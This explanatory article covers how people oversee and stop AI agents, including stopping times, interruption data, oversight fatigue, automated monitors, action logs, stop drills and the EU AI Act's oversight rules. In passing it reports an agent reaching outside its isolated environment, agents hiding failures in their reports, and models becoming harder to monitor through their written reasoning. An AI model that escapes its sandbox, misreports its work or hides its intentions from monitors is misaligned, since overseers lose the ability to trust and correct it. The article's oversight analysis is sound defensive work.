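The 35 seconds start only when someone orders a stop. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitor flagged a training run in which an agent had reached outside its isolated environment. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

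The table converts these times into actions, again assuming two a second.

| Period | Length | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 1,800 |
| From the alert to the start of the review | 3 minutes | 360 |
| From the review to the end of the run | Nearly 2.5 hours | Nearly 18,000 |
| For comparison, a 35-second halt | 35 seconds | 70 |

Nearly all the delay came after a person had started looking at the problem. An instant alert would have shortened the delay by less than a tenth, and a reliable halt command would have helped only once the staff had agreed to use it.

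The overseer therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for what happens while people are still deciding. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stops a run if staff can't clear the flag in that time. This rule is management by consent, since the run continues only if somebody agrees that it should. The September run shows that a company also has to test whether the automatic stop works and whether its staff know the rule.

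### How users supervise agents in practice

OpenAI's research staff have monitoring systems that most people lack. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use covers more ordinary settings. Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, a product that people use mainly for programming. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Those calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't link them into sessions.

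Agents usually work only briefly before stopping. Anthropic measured how long an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn, as these periods are called, took about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

The growth was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests that users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

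#### What interruptions show

Experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were actively monitoring the agent.

The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. Users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Many interruptions therefore did not involve catching a mistake. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many mistakes users missed, or how long they took to notice the ones they caught.

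People were less involved in more complex tasks. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals seemed to have some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex goals. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But a complex task also gives an agent more chances to go wrong in ways that are hard for a user to spot.

The agent can also stop itself. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), while 11% of pauses were to get approval before acting. If an agent stops before making a mistake, the stopping distance is zero. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

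#### Limits of the study

The study's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible matters for stopping distance. If irreversible calls occurred at random at that rate, 70 more calls would include at least one about 43% of the time. But when an agent has gone wrong, its calls aren't random, so the risk depends on what it is doing. An agent stuck rereading a file may make no irreversible calls, while one sending the wrong email to a whole mailing list may make only irreversible calls.

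The study's estimate that 73% of calls had a human in the loop is uncertain because Claude classified the calls. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data, so they checked the method against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the estimate is probably too high. But a person may have reviewed some of the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

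Claude could see the instructions and conversation behind each API call, but Anthropic couldn't reconstruct how separate calls combined into longer sequences, so the study could miss harm that built up over time. Claude also couldn't reliably tell real actions from tests, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security evaluations. Because the study sampled individual calls, an agent that edits files 500 times counts for much more than one that sends a single payment.

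All the data come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked users to approve each step by default. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default instead. Some of the change with experience may reflect users switching off a default they disliked. The pattern also may not hold outside programming, since a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while a lawyer may need hours to check a contract.

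Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require people to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but most testers in its later experiment approved a dangerous command, which also suggests that routine approval offers little protection. Neither study shows that people who monitor agents instead of approving each action will intervene soon enough.

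### Why watching is hard

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervisors need. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As an automated system becomes more capable, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when the system fails.

People pay less attention to an agent that usually gets things right. They handle routine decisions quickly and by habit, and they don't easily switch to careful analysis mid-task. But an overseer has to make that switch at the few moments that matter, often after hours of uneventful output. Billings had the same worry about airline pilots with little to do.

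Relying on agents weakens people's skills too. A programmer who leaves all the debugging to an agent gets less practice at finding faults, and a beginner who starts with an agent may never learn. Experts also rely on agents too much when they work slightly outside their own field, for example when an experienced developer uses an unfamiliar programming language.

Overseers may also lose track of what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts usually save time, but when the agent departs from its plan, the developer first has to work out what state the project is in, and so takes longer to decide.

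Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position and don't measure how much worse overseers of agents become, or how quickly. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays or asking a chatbot questions. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is compatible with this position, because a user can become better at working with an agent while becoming worse at the work itself.

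They recommend that developers add pauses at important points and design displays that help a returning user catch up. Employers should rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them maintain their skills. For instance, a team could have its programmers fix some bugs each week without an agent.

#### How many agents one person can oversee

Suppose each agent works alone for *w* minutes and then needs *h* minutes of a person's attention. The largest number of agents that one person can serve without keeping any of them waiting is:

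*N* = *w*/*h* + 1

If agents each work for 45 minutes and then need five minutes of a person's attention, one person can supervise ten of them. If they work for 45 seconds, the median turn length in Anthropic's study, and then need 30 seconds of attention, one person can supervise only two. The practical limit is lower because both figures assume that agents need attention at evenly spaced times.

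This limit applies only to answering agents that have stopped. Noticing a problem in an agent that is still running is harder. An overseer who checks ten agents in rotation, spending one minute on each, leaves each one unwatched for nine minutes at a time, during which an agent making one call every 11 seconds makes about 49 calls. With 20 agents, each goes unwatched for 19 minutes and makes about 104 calls. Adding agents therefore increases the number of calls each one can make before the overseer stops it, even if no agent works faster.

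#### Who is supposed to step in

Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that responsibility can become diffuse when agents work as a team. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than agents working alone and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming a safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

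The experiment was about AI agents, but it would be sensible to make one person responsible among human overseers too. If five people receive an alert and any of them can stop the agent, each may assume that another is dealing with it. The company should name the person on duty and a deputy who takes over if that person doesn't respond within a set time.

### What automated monitors add

An automated monitor can read every call without tiring, which shortens the time it takes to notice a problem. If it checks calls before they run, as Anthropic's auto mode classifier does, the calls it blocks never add to the stopping distance. If it reviews the record as the agent works, some actions will already have taken effect, but it can consider many actions together.

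Long tasks require checking sequences of actions as well as single calls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an internal trial of a model built to work for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests, added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, and gave users a better view of the agent and more control over it.

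OpenAI's monitoring system reads the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, and other programs look for signs of trouble in the model's internal state. Anything suspicious goes to an automated investigator, which can call in staff. The Next Web reports that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A small company might therefore reserve such checks for agents that can move money or change production systems.

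A monitor that depends on a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat than when it leaves it out. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Overseers should therefore not assume that a monitor will work as well on a new model as it did on last year's.

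#### When most alarms are false

Suppose ten agents make 4,000 calls each, and one call in 4,000 is harmful. A monitor with the error rates that Anthropic first reported for its classifier would flag about eight of the ten harmful calls, along with about 160 harmless ones. About 19 in 20 alarms would be false, even though the monitor lets through about 99.6% of harmless calls. A person who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need 84 minutes to review them all, and might stop reading carefully after a few dozen false ones.

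Auto mode avoids much of this problem by returning a blocked call to the agent, which can often find another way to do the task. A company can also let the monitor pause an agent first and ask a person afterwards. This makes sense when a pause does little harm. A mistaken ten-minute pause delays a draft report by only ten minutes, but pausing an agent halfway through moving a customer database may do more harm than the agent's suspected mistake.

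### What belongs in an action log

After an alarm, a good log helps the overseer decide what to do and repair the damage more quickly. An agent's own summary is a poor substitute. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that hid failures. The software around the agent should therefore write the log and keep it where the agent can't change it.

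The table shows what Nina would need in the log of an agent that deletes branches.

| Entry | Example | What Nina can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, principal and grant | Branch agent, acting for Nina, until 18:00 | Check whether the action was authorised |
| Exact call, recorded before it runs | Delete "nina/old-invoices" | See what the agent attempted, even if it crashed |
| Result, recorded afterwards | The server confirmed the deletion | Find calls that may or may not have worked |
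| Prior state | Where the branch pointed | Restore the branch |
| Assumptions | No record of a review, so the agent took it as finished | Spot a guess |
| Parent agent | Started by Nina's main agent | Find and stop related agents |
| Recovery deadline | 30 days after the deletion | Decide what to check first |
| Approvals and stops | Who approved what, when someone ordered a stop and when it took effect | Measure how long each decision and each halt took |

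The last entry lets a company calculate how much an agent can do before staff stop it. If the log shows that staff took 40 minutes to respond to the last alert, a faster monitor won't help much.

Few people will read 4,000 entries from top to bottom, so their order matters. A log sorted by time puts a harmless file search next to an email that the mail system will release in four minutes. Sorting changes by recovery deadline would put the email first. The log will also contain private data that the agent has read, so the company has to restrict access to the log and decide how long to keep it.

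Wang and colleagues studied 695 AI incidents from two public databases. They conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how a company has deployed an agent as well as on the model. They distinguish cases where no intervention came in time from cases where an intervention or a handover to a person failed. But the reports seldom recorded whether the agent needed approval or could run in the background, so Wang and colleagues could sort the incidents only into low and high autonomy. Nobody can work out from these records how long people typically take to stop a failing agent.

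### Stopping partway through a task

CIOL notes that a research job can keep running after Control Room has revoked its authorisation, though it can't get any more output from the model. In an office, the equivalent might be a script that the agent started a minute earlier, an email waiting in a queue or a sub-agent with its own credential.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a drill for finding such leftovers. Staff give a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a notice to a supplier and an account update that are both waiting in a queue. They withdraw the agent's permission halfway through. Someone then checks, without relying on the agent's control screen, that:

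- the queued actions did not run;
- the agent's credentials no longer work;
- any tasks it had passed on have stopped;
- the log recorded what happened.

Tsipursky's opinion article for network operators gives no results from such drills, but the idea is easy to try. A company could also time the drill and repeat it whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

Even when a stop works perfectly, it can cause problems by leaving a task half done. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice and then mark it as paid in the accounts. If the overseer stops it between these two steps, the invoice will still look unpaid, and a clerk may pay it again.

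Railways distinguish between an emergency stop and a co-operative revocation, which a train accepts only if it can stop in time. An agent could have two similar commands. An ordinary stop would let it finish the current invoice or batch but start nothing new. An emergency stop would immediately cut off its access to its model and credentials, leaving people to sort out any unfinished work.

An ordinary stop lets the agent finish its current batch, so the agent does more before it halts. If it moves 50 customer records a second in batches of 1,000, finishing a batch can take another 20 seconds. The wait is worthwhile if the overseer only suspects a formatting mistake. But if the agent is sending the records to a stranger, every second adds to the harm, and the overseer should use the emergency stop even though the database will need repair.

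### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
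- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so the overseer should have a log.

Many agents fall outside these rules because the Act classifies systems mainly by their use. Nannini and colleagues list an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, so Article 14 covers it. Ordinary programming and customer service agents are usually subject only to lighter duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system. An agent could therefore do serious damage, such as deleting a company's production database, without being covered by Article 14.

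The Act sets no maximum time for noticing a fault or halting a system. A stop button that takes 35 seconds to work might be fast enough for an agent that ranks job applicants, if a recruiter reads the ranking the next day, but it would be too slow for an agent that sends rejection emails as soon as it decides. European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026. The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded in a report cited by Nannini and colleagues that the planned standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents.

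Nannini and colleagues also argue that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An overseer can't recognise unexpected behaviour without a record of what the agent normally does.

A provider may meet every requirement on paper and still leave the overseer with an impossible job. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. A company could test this by planting a harmless fault in a running agent, without warning the person on duty, and timing how long that person takes to notice it, stop the agent and restore the data. If the total exceeds the recovery window, the company should slow the agent down, narrow its authority or lengthen the window.
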